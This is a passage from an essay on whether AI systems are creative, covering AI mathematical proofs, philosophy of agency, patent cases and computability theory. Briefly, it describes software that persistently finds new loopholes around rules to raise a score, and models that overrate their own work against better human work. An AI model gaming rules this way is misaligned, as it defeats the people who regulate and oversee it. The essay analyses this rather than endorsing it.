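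Epoch AI drew the tasks for its next test from its own staff's work, much of which calls for judgment more than great originality. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that none of six recent models met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

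Reusing old ideas is a failure of originality. The other faults are failures of evaluation, which Wiggins treated as a separate part of a creative system, with its own rules, E. A mathematician using Lean gets part of E from outside, while a researcher without such a checker has to supply all of it, and someone who cannot see that their first attempt is worse than a colleague's has no reason to make a second. Ease of checking and creativity are therefore largely compatible explanations. If being creative includes recognising which of one's ideas are good, a system that needs an outside checker lacks part of what creativity requires, and in 2026 that lack was most noticeable where no checker existed.

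### Who asks the questions

People had posed all four questions. OpenAI concluded from the unit distance result that AI can help search, suggest and verify, while people choose the problems that matter. Some critics think creativity lies in choosing the problems. Less than a week after the Riemann proof, a fellow researcher told the mathematician Olle Häggström that AI is incapable of genuine creativity, and that this is why no AI has independently come up with a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis.

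In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) replied that AI could hardly have met this standard yet. A problem gains that kind of prestige through a social process that takes years, and the best models had been capable of independent research-level mathematics for less than one year. The history of the hypothesis supports him. Riemann mentioned it in passing in a paper on prime numbers and set it aside after a few brief attempts at a proof. David Hilbert put it on his list of problems for the new century 41 years after the paper appeared. Almost no mathematicians have posed a question of that standing, and nobody concludes that the others lack creativity.

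The reply shows only that the absence of a famous question posed by an AI is weak evidence, not that AI systems can pose good questions. A small piece of evidence that they can comes from August 2026, when Anthropic asked Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but its attempt produced an unintended new result about the zeros of the zeta function, which it offered to write up as a paper. Still, finding a new result during a failed proof is far short of posing a question that occupies other people for a century.

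In a fairer test, experts would compare new questions from AI systems and from mathematicians without knowing the source of each. But when Si, Hashimoto and Yang tried this with research proposals, the reviewers overrated the model's ideas until someone had carried them out. A more reliable measure is whether mathematicians take up a question and learn something from it, which, as Häggström said, requires waiting.

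Choosing a question also involves deciding whether anyone wants the answer. After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) mocked the complaint by imagining G. H. Hardy making it to Ramanujan, whose identities nobody had asked for either. Mathematicians had asked these questions, many of them in print, but the group had not asked for a company to answer hundreds of them at once.

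### Whether any of it was transformation

Any proof in Lean is exploration in one sense, because the axioms stay fixed. Sutherland confirmed that the Riemann proof depends only on three standard axioms. The theorem already followed from them before Claude existed, just as move 37 was legal before AlphaGo played it. It is more interesting to compare the proof with the ideas and habits of the mathematicians who had worked on the problem.

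By that comparison, the unit distance proof is what Boden called combination, since it joins two familiar areas of mathematics that few people had thought to connect. It could still change the field. In the companion paper, which OpenAI quotes, the mathematician Thomas Bloom wrote that number theory has much more to contribute to such questions than people had suspected, and that he expected number theorists to look closely at other open problems in discrete geometry. If they do, geometers will have changed their shared method of search, Wiggins's T, but not their idea of what counts as a geometrical problem or a valid answer.

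The Riemann proof is harder to classify. In March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, recalls this prediction and reports that mathematicians have so far found no new type of mathematics in the proof. Tao's first impression, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), was that the proof used the full power of modern work in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a large web of conjectured and proved links between number theory and other fields. This suggests that the proof combines existing tools in a new way, on an enormous scale.

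Zador, who is not a mathematician, tried to measure the breadth of the Riemann proof. With Claude's help, he sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof was the broadest of the five. Its steps spanned the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29 per cent of the links between steps joined two different fields. These figures may exaggerate how much mathematics the argument needs. The sorting relied on the names of files and results, and Alpöge has said most of the material is probably unnecessary.

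Zador also compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, which searched through far more chess positions than a person could consider. The comparison is partly apt, since a system trained on the literature of every field can look in more places than any specialist. But Deep Blue followed a fixed procedure from a given position, whereas Alpöge spent months with Claude working out which simpler problem to imitate.

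None of the four results is clearly a transformation. The best candidate is the chain of theta lifts, which gets longer as the primes under study get larger. If mathematicians treat it as a new kind of object and build a theory around it, they may later say that the proof changed the rules of their subject. The attack on HAWK is the clearest case of exploration, because experts had spent two years looking for that kind of attack.

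The 2026 discoveries give partial support to premise 2, that nobody can list in advance what learning systems will find. Nobody foresaw when the discoveries would come. Mowshowitz notes that in July 2026 forecasts on Metaculus put a resolution of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and still put it around 2035 just before the announcement. But mathematicians had long lists of open problems, and cryptographers knew that somebody might break HAWK. The discoveries fit the mild reading of the premise, that people can name the kinds of thing a system will find but not the particular items. They add little to the case for the strong reading, which rests on examples like Thompson's circuit.

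### A proof that nobody has read

Nobody has read the Riemann proof from beginning to end. Alpöge first said a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, but later admitted he was joking and put it at about 60,000 (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's short summary read as if an insane person had written it, and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

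The proof is new, and it surprised almost everyone. It is also clearly valuable, because mathematicians have published many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and all of these now hold unconditionally. It therefore meets Boden's three conditions for creativity whether or not anyone reads it. It establishes a theorem even if nobody reads it, just as Thompson's circuit told two signals apart before anyone knew how.

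*If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) describes a widespread view among mathematicians that proofs have always been a proxy for the subject's real aim, human understanding, and that they lose value as a proxy once a machine can produce them without it. Sanderson proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations" as well as proofs. Tao (2026) raised a similar worry in September, before the results on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Proving that their solutions stay smooth would barely change weather forecasting, so much of the problem's value lay in what people would learn by solving it. Tao feared that an AI-generated solution might spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

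This is a good reason to want an explanation, but it doesn't make the discovery uncreative. A mathematician who finds a proof usually understands it, so readers can learn the idea from the same text that establishes the result. The Lean code records every step of the argument, but the idea is still hard to find in it. A proof that is easy to read can also be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that about eight hours later, several readers using AI models had reported problems in the draft.

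Providing a readable text alongside a Lean proof may not solve the problem, since the two can differ. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. Someone could read such a written proof in full and learn an argument that no computer had checked.

How much people can learn from the Riemann proof will depend on whether they can shorten it, which they began trying to do at once. By 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) had used one mathematician's simplification and another's exposition to give a short derivation of the hypothesis from a statement about averages of a sum over primes. The derivation still assumes a bound from the number-theoretic stage of the argument, where most of the difficulty lies and where Claude proposed its chain of theta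 lifts.

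## Whether creativity requires an agent that understands

When mathematicians verified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge had produced with Claude, they did not need to decide whether Claude understood it. Some philosophers think that Claude's creativity depends on exactly this. The Lovelace test asks what a program's designers can explain, whereas these philosophers ask what the program itself intends, understands or cares about. Their argument has three premises:

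- A product is creative only if an agent deserves credit for it.
- To deserve that credit, the agent must intend what it does, understand it or have a stake in the result. Philosophers differ on which of these it needs.
- Present AI systems lack these things.

If all three are true, present systems are not creative, whatever they produce. In *Creativity, Agency, and AI*, Helliwell gives a short version of the argument, in which agency means the capacity for intentional action and intentional action requires mental states. She doubts that the conclusion follows as straightforwardly as it seems to.

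### Diamonds, snowflakes and dinosaurs

The philosopher Berys Gaut, in a passage Brainard quotes in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, defends the first premise with examples of things that nobody made. An oyster can grow a beautiful new pearl, and movements of the earth's crust can produce unique diamonds. If making new and valuable things were enough for creativity, the oyster and the crust would be creative. Gaut says they are not, because neither is an agent. "Creative" is a term of praise, and people praise only agents and what agents make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the examples of an intricate snowflake and a snowboarder whose tracks happen to form a pleasing pattern from above. The snowboarder is an agent but did not intend the pattern, so some philosophers also require intention.

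Paul and Stokes, in *Attributing Creativity*, argue that a thing counts as creative only if the right kind of process produced it. Someone who finds a captivating arrangement of stones on a beach might call it creative. If they then learn that wind and waves put the stones there, they may still admire the arrangement, but they will probably stop calling it creative. Stokes and Paul, in *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, similarly present readers with pictures by an up-and-coming artist who takes requests from fans, then reveal that the artist is a computer program. They expect readers to still find the pictures serene or arresting, but to hesitate to call the program creative.

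These cases show that people's use of the word depends on what they believe about a thing's origin, but they don't show that creativity requires an agent. Wind and waves arrange stones well only by luck, and luck could be the reason we don't call them creative. Duede, in *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity*, reports general agreement that an approach is not creative if it relies centrally on guessing, luck, a random process or brute force. His example is adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100. A computer can add them one at a time. Gauss noticed that 1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on up to 50 + 51 all make 101, so the total is 50 × 101 = 5,050. Both methods give the right answer, but only Gauss's uses the structure of the problem. A program that discovered the pairing would also differ from the brute-force program in this way, whether or not it was an agent.

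People may also care about agency mainly as evidence of ability. Someone who spills paint and gets a beautiful pattern will probably get a mess next time, while someone who meant to paint it can probably paint another. If people value the ability, they have good reason to ask about intentions, but a system could demonstrate the same ability by succeeding repeatedly.

Biological evolution is a harder case for Gaut than diamonds, because it is not an agent and its successes are not just luck. *Creativity Without Agency* (Currie and Turner, 2023) gives the example of the ceratopsids, the dinosaur group that includes *Triceratops*, which evolved a wide variety of horns and frills from a common template. Mutations may be random, but selection favours those that suit the environment. Currie and Turner find all three of Boden's kinds of creativity in evolution. Single-celled organisms combine genes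 by exchanging them, populations explore possible bodies, and the first many-celled organisms changed the space of possible bodies by allowing much larger ones.

Currie and Turner agree that nobody should praise evolution, but they deny that creativity has to deserve praise. Gaut regards imagination as a vehicle for creativity, meaning that people often use it to be creative but it is not what makes them creative. Currie and Turner extend this view to understanding and goals. A defender of the first premise can answer that evolution is creative only metaphorically, since it was not trying to make a horn. Currie and Turner are willing to consider two concepts of creativity, one for agents and one for everything else. They think this would be a major concession, because creativity without an agent would still have much of the same value.

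Evolved technology also raises a problem for the first premise. Adrian Thompson neither intended nor foresaw the electromagnetic coupling that his evolved circuit relied on. If the circuit was creative, either Thompson deserves credit for a solution he had not thought of, or a creative product can exist without a creator. Refusing to call the circuit creative would save the premise, but that is a decision about how to use a word and does not change what evolutionary search can produce.

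### What kind of agent

Gaut calls what creative agents need "flair". An agent with flair acts on purpose, understands the field, can judge when its rules apply, and keeps evaluating the work to know when to continue, change course or stop. Currie and Turner give the example of Georges de Mestral, who became fascinated in 1941 by the burrs that clung to his dog and spent roughly eight years developing Velcro. He switched from cotton to nylon because cotton wore out quickly, a decision that required some understanding of what the fastener had to do. Helliwell, in *Can AI create with flair*, separates flair from agency and considers whether it could identify creative processes in things that are not agents.

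Brainard suggests that a creative act must not only be intentional but also reveal what the agent stands for. A person who tries out new movements to loosen a stiff arm acts intentionally and follows no routine, but nobody would call this a creative achievement. In May 2023 Brainard asked ChatGPT for a sonnet about cheese and got a funny one that praised cheddar and brie. It would be silly to conclude that ChatGPT deeply appreciates cheese, so the poem reveals nothing about its values, and Brainard denies that ChatGPT is responsible for the poem in the way an author would be. She does not think that the engineers, the people who wrote the training text or she herself were responsible for it either.

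This condition fits poems better than proofs. Readers of a love poem may care whether the poet has been in love, but Gauss's method of summing numbers in pairs would be just as clever if he had disliked arithmetic. Brainard would say that a scientist's hypothesis reveals a commitment to understanding the world, and she turns this into a further condition that creativity requires curiosity.

Brainard starts from another principle of Gaut's, that nobody can act creatively while knowing in advance exactly what they will make and how. If two carpenters build equally beautiful dolls' houses, one following a plan from a library book and the other working out the design along the way, only the second is creative. Creating therefore involves finding something out, and Brainard infers that a creative person must be motivated partly by wanting to find it out. In *What is Creativity?* she describes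 creativity as a kind of successful exploration that only agents can achieve.

Many creative people have had other motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two of Gaut's examples. The inventor Paul MacCready said he took up human-powered flight to pay his debts with the prize money. One historian thinks that Polish codebreakers beat the French to the Enigma code because they were more frightened of a German invasion. Brainard can reply that these people still wanted to know how to fly or how to read the messages, if only as a means to something else. But a program that gathers information because this raises its score also seeks knowledge as a means. Brainard excludes such a program by relying on a further claim, that it does not matter to an AI model whether it learns anything.

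The philosopher Sean Dorrance Kelly gives more weight to the community than to the individual mind. Bozenhard quotes his 2019 prediction that human creative achievement, because it is socially embedded, would not succumb to advances in AI. Kelly thought Arnold Schoenberg was a creative innovator partly because people could see in his new way of composing a vision of what the world should be. A program might produce the same notes without offering anyone such a vision.

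If creativity depends on social practices, however, a change in those practices could extend it to machines. Bozenhard develops a practice-based account, inspired by Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule, which treats creativity as many-sided and distributed. He also describes how much opinions about who can be creative have changed. Plato held that the Muse spoke through poets, and on this view Homer originated nothing and understood little of what he said. The word "creativity" apparently dates only from 1875.

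This history shows that the concept can change, but not that it should. People presumably began to credit poets partly because they stopped believing in the Muses, and they would need a comparable reason to credit machines. They might have one if mathematicians came to treat a system as a colleague, by asking for its reasons, arguing with it and building on its suggestions. Alpöge's months of work with Claude were at least a step in that direction.

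### Whether present systems fall short

Brainard limited her claims to the language models available to the public in summer 2023, and some of her evidence is now out of date. She cited a finding that GPT-4 had nothing like a scratchpad for intermediate steps and reviewed its answers only when a user asked. This mattered because, on one influential account, artists accept or reject each new idea after considering how it fits with the rest of the work. Current models write out long chains of reasoning, and agents test and revise their work over many hours. Epoch AI has complained that they rely on first attempts, but this is a criticism of how well they revise.

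Her evidence about motivation has a different weakness. When she gave ChatGPT a chance to show curiosity, it answered that it had no preferences. But developers train models in how to answer questions about themselves, so this denial is weak evidence, as a stated preference would have been.

A better argument concerns where goals come from. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2017), in *Addressing the “Why?” in Computational Creativity*, observed that creative programs generally cannot explain why they are being creative without ultimately referring to their designers' values and goals. This is still largely true. In August 2026, Claude offered to write up a result nobody had asked for, but it had found the result while working on a task people had set.

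People also work toward goals set by others, as Michelangelo did when a pope commissioned him to paint the Sistine Chapel ceiling, and they don't choose their most basic drives either. But Michelangelo could be proud or ashamed of the ceiling, and nobody has shown that anything is at stake for Claude in a proof. Guckelsberger and his co-authors proposed a minimal model of an agent with its own creative intentions, and deliberately avoided using humans as the standard.

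Marta Halina's 2021 paper *Insightful Artificial Intelligence* bears on whether present systems lack understanding. Psychologists use "insight" to mean solving a problem by seeing it in a new way rather than by applying a standard method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Halina suggests that AlphaGo's search may amount to "mental scenario building", a kind of imagination. The program simulates moves before playing one, much as a person might picture turning a sofa on its end before trying to get it through a door.

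Halina granted that AlphaGo could do this only in Go. That limitation matters less now that language models work across many subjects. A critic can still say that calculating consequences is not the same as grasping them. The philosopher John Searle argued more generally that a computer manipulates symbols without understanding what they mean. Halina's account covers the part of understanding that affects how well a system plays. If truly grasping consequences adds something that never affects play, knowing that a system lacks it doesn't help anyone predict what the system will do next.

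Zeng (2026), in *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?*, proposes a test that considers more than the product but makes no claim about consciousness or personhood. On this account, a creative machine represents its surroundings, chooses which part to deal with, and identifies a conflict there, meaning something missing, blocked or unstable. It then intervenes, observes the consequences, updates its knowledge and decides again where to look. Zeng uses "intention" to mean only goal-directed action that responds to its consequences, even if people assigned the goal. A machine can meet Zeng's ten requirements to varying degrees. Zeng thinks that current systems are powerful generators, but that this alone does not make them genuinely creative.

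An agent that repairs software already goes through much of this cycle. It finds a failing test, changes the code, runs the test again and decides what to examine next. But Zeng also requires that values guide what the machine attends to, and that it live alongside people in a way that preserves their agency. These are sensible things to want from a machine, but they seem too strict as conditions for creativity, because a burglar who invents a new way to open safes is being creative.

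### Explanations and persons

For the physicist David Deutsch, creativity of the human kind is the ability to create explanations, meaning accounts of how and why things work. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argued that this ability is what makes something a person. Evolution also produces knowledge, such as the information in a bird's genes about how to build a wing, but it does not produce explanations. Deutsch applied the idea to computers in his essay *Creative Blocks* (2012). The argument goes roughly as follows:

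1. A universal computer can in principle simulate any physical system as accurately as one likes, and a brain is a physical system.
2. Some program could therefore do what a brain does, including creating explanations.
3. Anything that can create explanations is a person, whatever it is made of.
4. Such a program would therefore have a person's rights.

Deutsch concluded that treating such a program like ordinary software would be slavery, and that programming it while it ran would be a form of education. He also asked whether identical copies of it would get one vote or many, and whether deleting one would be murder.

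Deutsch did not think that any existing program was a person. In a public conversation with OpenAI's Sam Altman in September 2025, he said he had once believed that a program could not hold an open-ended conversation unless it had general intelligence, and that ChatGPT had proved him wrong. He still did not think ChatGPT had the human kind of creativity. In answer to a question from Altman, he said a future model would convince him if it solved quantum gravity and could tell the story of how it did so and why it had chosen that problem.

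The discoveries of 2026 do not meet this standard, because people chose the problems, but they come closer to it than ordinary conversation does. The unit distance proof contains something like an explanation, since it connects the number of unit distances to the symmetries of a number system.

Even if a system met Deutsch's standard, its rights would depend on step 3, which many people would reject. Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that the question about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. A mouse can probably feel pain, although it creates no explanations. Evolution, which was creative enough to produce the mouse, feels nothing. On this view, creativity is not evidence of feeling, and a machine could prove many famous theorems and still be impossible to harm. Deutsch can reply that evolution lacks the explanatory kind of creativity, and he has suggested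 that consciousness may come with that kind, but this remains a guess without a good theory of explanatory creativity or consciousness.

Fessenko's *Can Artificial Intelligence (Re)Define Creativity?* treats conscious experience as central to creativity. If this is right, we have to know whether a machine is conscious before calling it creative in the full sense, and we cannot establish that from its discoveries alone.

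Legal personhood is a separate question, because the law treats companies as persons although nobody thinks a company feels pain. On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. His worry does not depend on creativity, since a firm could try to shift responsibility onto uncreative software. But if Deutsch were right about some future system, denying it rights to keep people accountable would wrong it. Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by protecting such a system from mistreatment, much as they protect animals from cruelty, without letting it take over anyone's liabilities.

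### Inventors and authors in court

In several cases involving AI-generated work, judges have mostly found that they did not need to decide whether a machine can create. From 2018 the American computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents in many countries, naming his AI system DABUS as the inventor of a food container and a flashing emergency light. Fessenko points out that the law rewards creative work for the novelty or originality of the result, which an AI system can achieve. Thaler's applications faced a different requirement, that an inventor be human. He also tried to register copyright in a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, listing another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, as its author.

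| Place and right | What happened |
|---|---|
| United States, patents | An appeals court ruled against Thaler in August 2022, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2023. |
| United Kingdom, patents | The Supreme Court ruled against him in December 2023. |
| Australia, patents | A judge ruled for him in July 2021. An appeals court reversed this in April 2022, and the High Court refused to hear a further appeal that November. |
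| Germany, patents | In June 2024 the Federal Court of Justice required a human inventor, but let Thaler name himself and add that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. |
| South Africa, patents | The patent office granted a patent in July 2021, without examining the merits of the application. |
| United States, copyright | An appeals court ruled against him in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. |

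The American patent decision rested on the Patent Act's use of the word "individual" for an inventor, which the court took to mean a human being. The court said it did not need to consider "metaphysical matters" about the nature of invention. In Britain, the Supreme Court assumed that DABUS had generated the inventions by itself, but still held that an inventor under the Patents Act 1977 must be a natural person. It added that the case was not about whether machine-generated advances should be patentable.

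The Australian judge who sided with Thaler also relied partly on language, observing that "inventor" is an agent noun like "dishwasher" or "lawnmower", and that such words can refer to a person or a thing. In the copyright case, the American court noted that the Copyright Act ties the length of protection to the author's life and mentions the author's heirs and signature, provisions that make little sense for a machine.

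A legislature could change any of these rules without learning anything new about creativity. The rulings still allow people to get patents or copyright for work they do with the help of AI, provided they contribute enough themselves. They also do not settle the philosophical argument, because a patent office that requires applicants to name a human inventor does not have to determine whether DABUS or Thaler invented the food container.

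### What depends on agency

A prize committee has to find out who contributed what, because credit should go to someone who deserves it. Likewise, there is little point in blaming a program that cannot understand the accusation or care about it, though the people who installed it may still have to pay for the damage. Moral status depends on whether a system can suffer or, if Deutsch is right, whether it can create explanations. Anyone deciding whether Claude deserves a share of a mathematics prize, or whether deleting it would be wrong, therefore has to consider at least some of the questions that Gaut, Brainard and Deutsch discuss.

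Regulators can usually leave these questions open. If a bank's software finds a way around a lending rule, borrowers suffer the same losses whether or not the software understands lending. The regulator needs to know what the software did, how often it will do it again and whether other banks use the same system. If a system persistently tends to find new ways to raise a score, that is enough to make premise 2 a practical concern.

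Some features of agency do matter for this purpose. Software that tries another route whenever one is blocked is harder to regulate than software that stops, because it may respond to the closing of one loophole by finding another. But software can persist in this way without intention, understanding or any stake in the result, as William Punch's search did when it broke another law of physics after the physicists made their correction.

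## Whether computation is creative by its nature

M. Beatrice Fazi, a philosopher of computation at the University of Sussex, does not require an agent for creativity or judge machines by comparison with people. The usual standard is whether people would call the same thing creative in a person. In *Can a machine think (anything new)?*, Fazi (2018) objects that this standard rewards machines for imitating people and overlooks whatever is new in how machines work. Deep Blue evaluated 200 million chess positions a second in its 1997 match against Garry Kasparov, and Fazi thinks it won because it worked in a way that no person does. She suggests that novelty in computing may come from following mechanical rules rather than breaking them.

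Many critics of digital culture believe that a computer can only return what people have put into it. Sack (2025) places Fazi in a wider debate about whether digital logic allows for contingency, which usually means that something could have been otherwise.

### From unsolvable problems to novelty

Fazi (2024), in *Machines That Create*, states her conclusion in its most general form, that "all computation is generative". Her argument, which she first made at length in her book *Contingent Computation* (2018), goes roughly as follows:

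1. A program is a formal system, meaning a set of rules for getting from some strings of symbols to others.
2. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can solve certain problems.
3. The rules therefore never close the system off. Someone can always add another axiom, or another step to the calculation.
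4. So every computation contains something indeterminate, and running the program makes it determinate.
5. Making something determinate brings something new into the world.

Steps 4 and 5 depend on the philosophy of Alfred North Whitehead, who thought that everything consists of brief events. Díaz Alva (2023) explains the connection in *Technics and Contingency*. For Whitehead, each event starts out partly indeterminate and becomes definite by drawing on earlier events and on abstract possibilities. Fazi treats a running computation as an event of this kind, and what Turing showed to be incomputable as the abstract possibilities it draws on.

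Fazi does not use "contingency" to mean randomness, unpredictability or error. So Feldt's aircraft brakes, which exploited an arithmetic overflow, would be no better an example of contingency than a program that works perfectly.

### The halting problem

The standard example of a problem that no program can solve is the halting problem, which is to tell whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Sometimes this is easy. A program that counts down from ten will stop, and one that keeps adding 1 to a number will not.

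In other cases it is very hard. Suppose a program counts the primes up to 2,657, then up to 2,658 and so on, and compares each count with the standard formula's estimate. It stops if the error at any number x exceeds √x × ln x / (8π). Mathematicians have known since the 1970s that this program runs forever if the Riemann hypothesis is true and stops if it is false. For decades nobody knew which it would do.

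No program can give the right answer in every case, for the following reason:

1. Suppose there were a program, Checker, that could read the text of any program and always say correctly whether that program stops when its input is its own text.
2. Someone could then write another program, Contrary, that passes its input to Checker and does the opposite of the answer. If Checker answers "stops", Contrary runs forever. If Checker answers "runs forever", Contrary stops.
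3. Now give Contrary its own text. Whatever Checker answers about Contrary is wrong, so Checker cannot exist.

Turing proved that no single method can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. This limits what a regulator can ask for, because it means no tool can tell, for every possible trading program, whether it would ever place a forbidden order. If such a tool existed, anyone could take a program that places no orders, add a forbidden order as its last line, and use the tool to find out whether the program ever gets that far, which would solve the halting problem. But a regulator could still refuse to license any program whose makers have not proved it safe, because Turing's result rules out only a single method that works for all programs. The limit applies to ordinary software as much as to learning systems.

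### Whether anything was open

Fazi needs to get from "no general method can decide this" to "something new comes about", and the theorems don't take her that far.

Turing's result applies to the infinite set of questions about whether programs stop, not to any one computation. For any single program, either always answering "it stops" or always answering "it runs forever" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which. So a program that multiplies 7 by 8 does not contain an unsolvable problem.

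Gödel's theorem applies to single statements, but not to the result of a computation that finishes. If a program stops and prints 56, the record of its steps amounts to a proof that it does so, and even a very weak system of arithmetic can reproduce that proof. A sound system can fail to settle whether a program stops only if the program runs forever. But step 4 requires some indeterminacy in every computation, including those that finish.

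A program also gives the same output whenever it has the same input and the same random numbers. It is hard to see what is still open before a calculator works out 7 × 8 for the second time. Whether the prime-counting program would ever stop was fixed from the start, and proving the Riemann hypothesis could change only what people knew about it. An outcome can reasonably be called "open" when people don't know it, but Fazi has ruled out that sense by denying that contingency is unpredictability.

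She could reply that the rules fix the result but do not produce it, just as a recipe fixes what a cake will be like but someone still has to bake it. Her 2024 article comes close to this when it describes a computation as bringing itself into being. The reply is true, but it does not use Gödel or Turing. It also applies to the cake, which is consistent with Whitehead's intention that his account cover everything that happens.

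*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) suggests a better way to say that following rules can produce something new. In standard information theory, a deterministic process cannot add information to its input, but the paper points out that this assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. For an observer with limited computing power, computation can create information. The paper proposes a measure called epiplexity for how much structure such an observer can learn from data, excluding anything that merely looks random to that observer.

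The rules of chess, for example, determine the best move in every position, but no person could work it out from the rules. Even grandmasters can therefore learn from patterns in AlphaZero's games, while someone who knows how to multiply can learn almost nothing from a calculator's answer. On this account, novelty comes in degrees and depends on the observer, whereas Fazi holds that it belongs to the computation itself.

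### Inside the program or around it

Díaz Alva says contingency may come from outside the computer, through the people, data and events a program deals with, or from computing itself. He is largely sympathetic to Fazi's case for the internal kind, but he thinks it covers only the formal side of computing. Computers are also physical things that add to the world. He therefore combines her account with that of the media theorist Mark Hansen, who stresses that sensors record things no person can perceive and that these records become material for later events. Fazi had criticised Hansen for paying too little attention to calculation, but Díaz Alva thinks the two accounts complement each other.

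In her reply, Fazi accepts the distinction and maintains that philosophers should look inside computing first. If they look only at a program's surroundings, she argues, they treat it as an extension of human life and miss what is unique to it. Hansen (2025), in *The Contingency of Process*, agrees that the accounts are compatible, but on slightly different terms, because he bases the incomputable on whatever in the sensible world computers cannot measure.

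Fazi puts machine learning on the external side because it deals with change by estimating probabilities from past data. She warns that her argument differs from popular claims about ChatGPT and similar systems, in which "generative" describes a type of statistical model. So her account gives no reason to think that learning systems are more creative than other programs.

In an algorithmic regime, too, external contingency matters most. A trading program may place the same orders whenever it receives the same prices, but the prices it receives depend partly on what other firms' programs have just done.

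### Programs that find their own rules

Luciana Parisi, who has written with Fazi about incomputability, gives learning a larger role. In *Critical Computation* she calls machine learning the "automation of automation", an idea she takes from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos. In ordinary programming, a person writes a rule and the computer applies it to data. In machine learning, the computer starts with data and the desired results, and finds a rule that connects them.

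A very small example is a program that fits straight lines. Given data that pair 0 with 32 and 100 with 212, it finds the rule "multiply by 1.8 and add 32", which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The program learned that rule without anyone typing it in, but a person decided that it should look for a straight line and how it should measure errors, and learning does not change those decisions. A large neural network can find far more complicated rules, but people have usually fixed how it searches too. Wiggins described the same pattern, in which a system changes its rules at one level by exploring at the level above.

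Parisi hopes that machines will go further and invent hypotheses, and she regards learning algorithms as a step towards this. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used the term abduction for reasoning that proposes an explanation. He distinguished it from deduction, which draws out what the premises already contain, and induction, which generalises from cases. A doctor uses abduction to infer a possible disease from symptoms. Parisi mentions programs that do something similar by inferring missing causes in an incomplete network. She concedes that automated systems do not yet know the rules by which they work.

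Parisi's argument also relies on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, whom she credits with showing that incomputability and randomness are a condition of computation (Parisi, 2015). In *Critical Computation* she adds that outputs are always bigger than inputs. Chaitin defined a number, Omega, as the probability that a randomly chosen program will stop. Omega has a definite value, but its digits follow no pattern and no program can print them all. However, Omega describes all programs taken together, and its randomness need not be present in any particular one.

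The claim about outputs is wrong as a general rule. A program that adds a column of figures turns many numbers into one. A short program can print a billion digits of pi, but the digits contain hardly any more information than the program does if we use Chaitin's measure, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a string.

### Creativity as what no algorithm can capture

The philosopher Dieter Mersch starts from the same theorems and reaches the opposite conclusion. In *(Un)creative Artificial Intelligence*, he discusses Turing's 1938 dissertation, which responded to Gödel by extending a logical system L to a more complete system L′, then to L″ and so on. Mersch holds that no general rule leads from one system to the next, so each step requires invention. He concludes that mathematics depends on creativity, which no algorithm can capture.

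The early steps do follow a rule, however. A program can add to L the axiom that L is consistent, then do the same to the new system, and repeat this any finite number of times. But no program can recognise every correct way to continue the series beyond all the finite steps.

Nobody has shown that people can do this either. Gödel concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every machine in mathematics or there are mathematical questions that people can never answer. Mersch appeals to this "disjunction" in *Kreativität und Künstliche Intelligenz*, but his argument requires the first half to be true, and Gödel did not prove which half is true.

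Mersch also argues that a creative act must include the ability to recognise what is worth keeping, because something new can be trivial. Georg Nees, who made computer graphics in the 1960s, stopped his program when a picture became too chaotic, so he was using his own taste to decide what counted as a success.

Mersch finds the same dependence in *Portrait of Edmond Belamy*, which Christie's sold in 2018 for $432,000. The system behind it was trained on 15,000 portraits. One network produced pictures, another tested whether they were typical of human work, and people then chose from the results. Mersch thinks the second network sorted the pictures without judging them.

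People did the judging in these examples, but that doesn't show that no program ever could. Epoch AI's 2026 tests give Mersch some support, since the models preferred their own output to better human work. But Mersch claims a permanent limit, and this weakness may disappear in later models. In *Kommentar* (2020), Trogemann, Heck and Kuhn agreed with many of his criticisms of AI art but objected to his understanding of algorithms and art.

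Mersch defines creativity as a leap that escapes calculation, so no discovery by a machine could easily count against his view. A mathematician might call it a leap to look for unit distances in algebraic number theory, but Mersch's definition excludes it once a program has done it. He says that if machines ever think, it will be a different kind of thinking. Fazi calls machine thought "alien" for much the same reason, but she sees the difference as a possible source of novelty.

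### The pocket calculator

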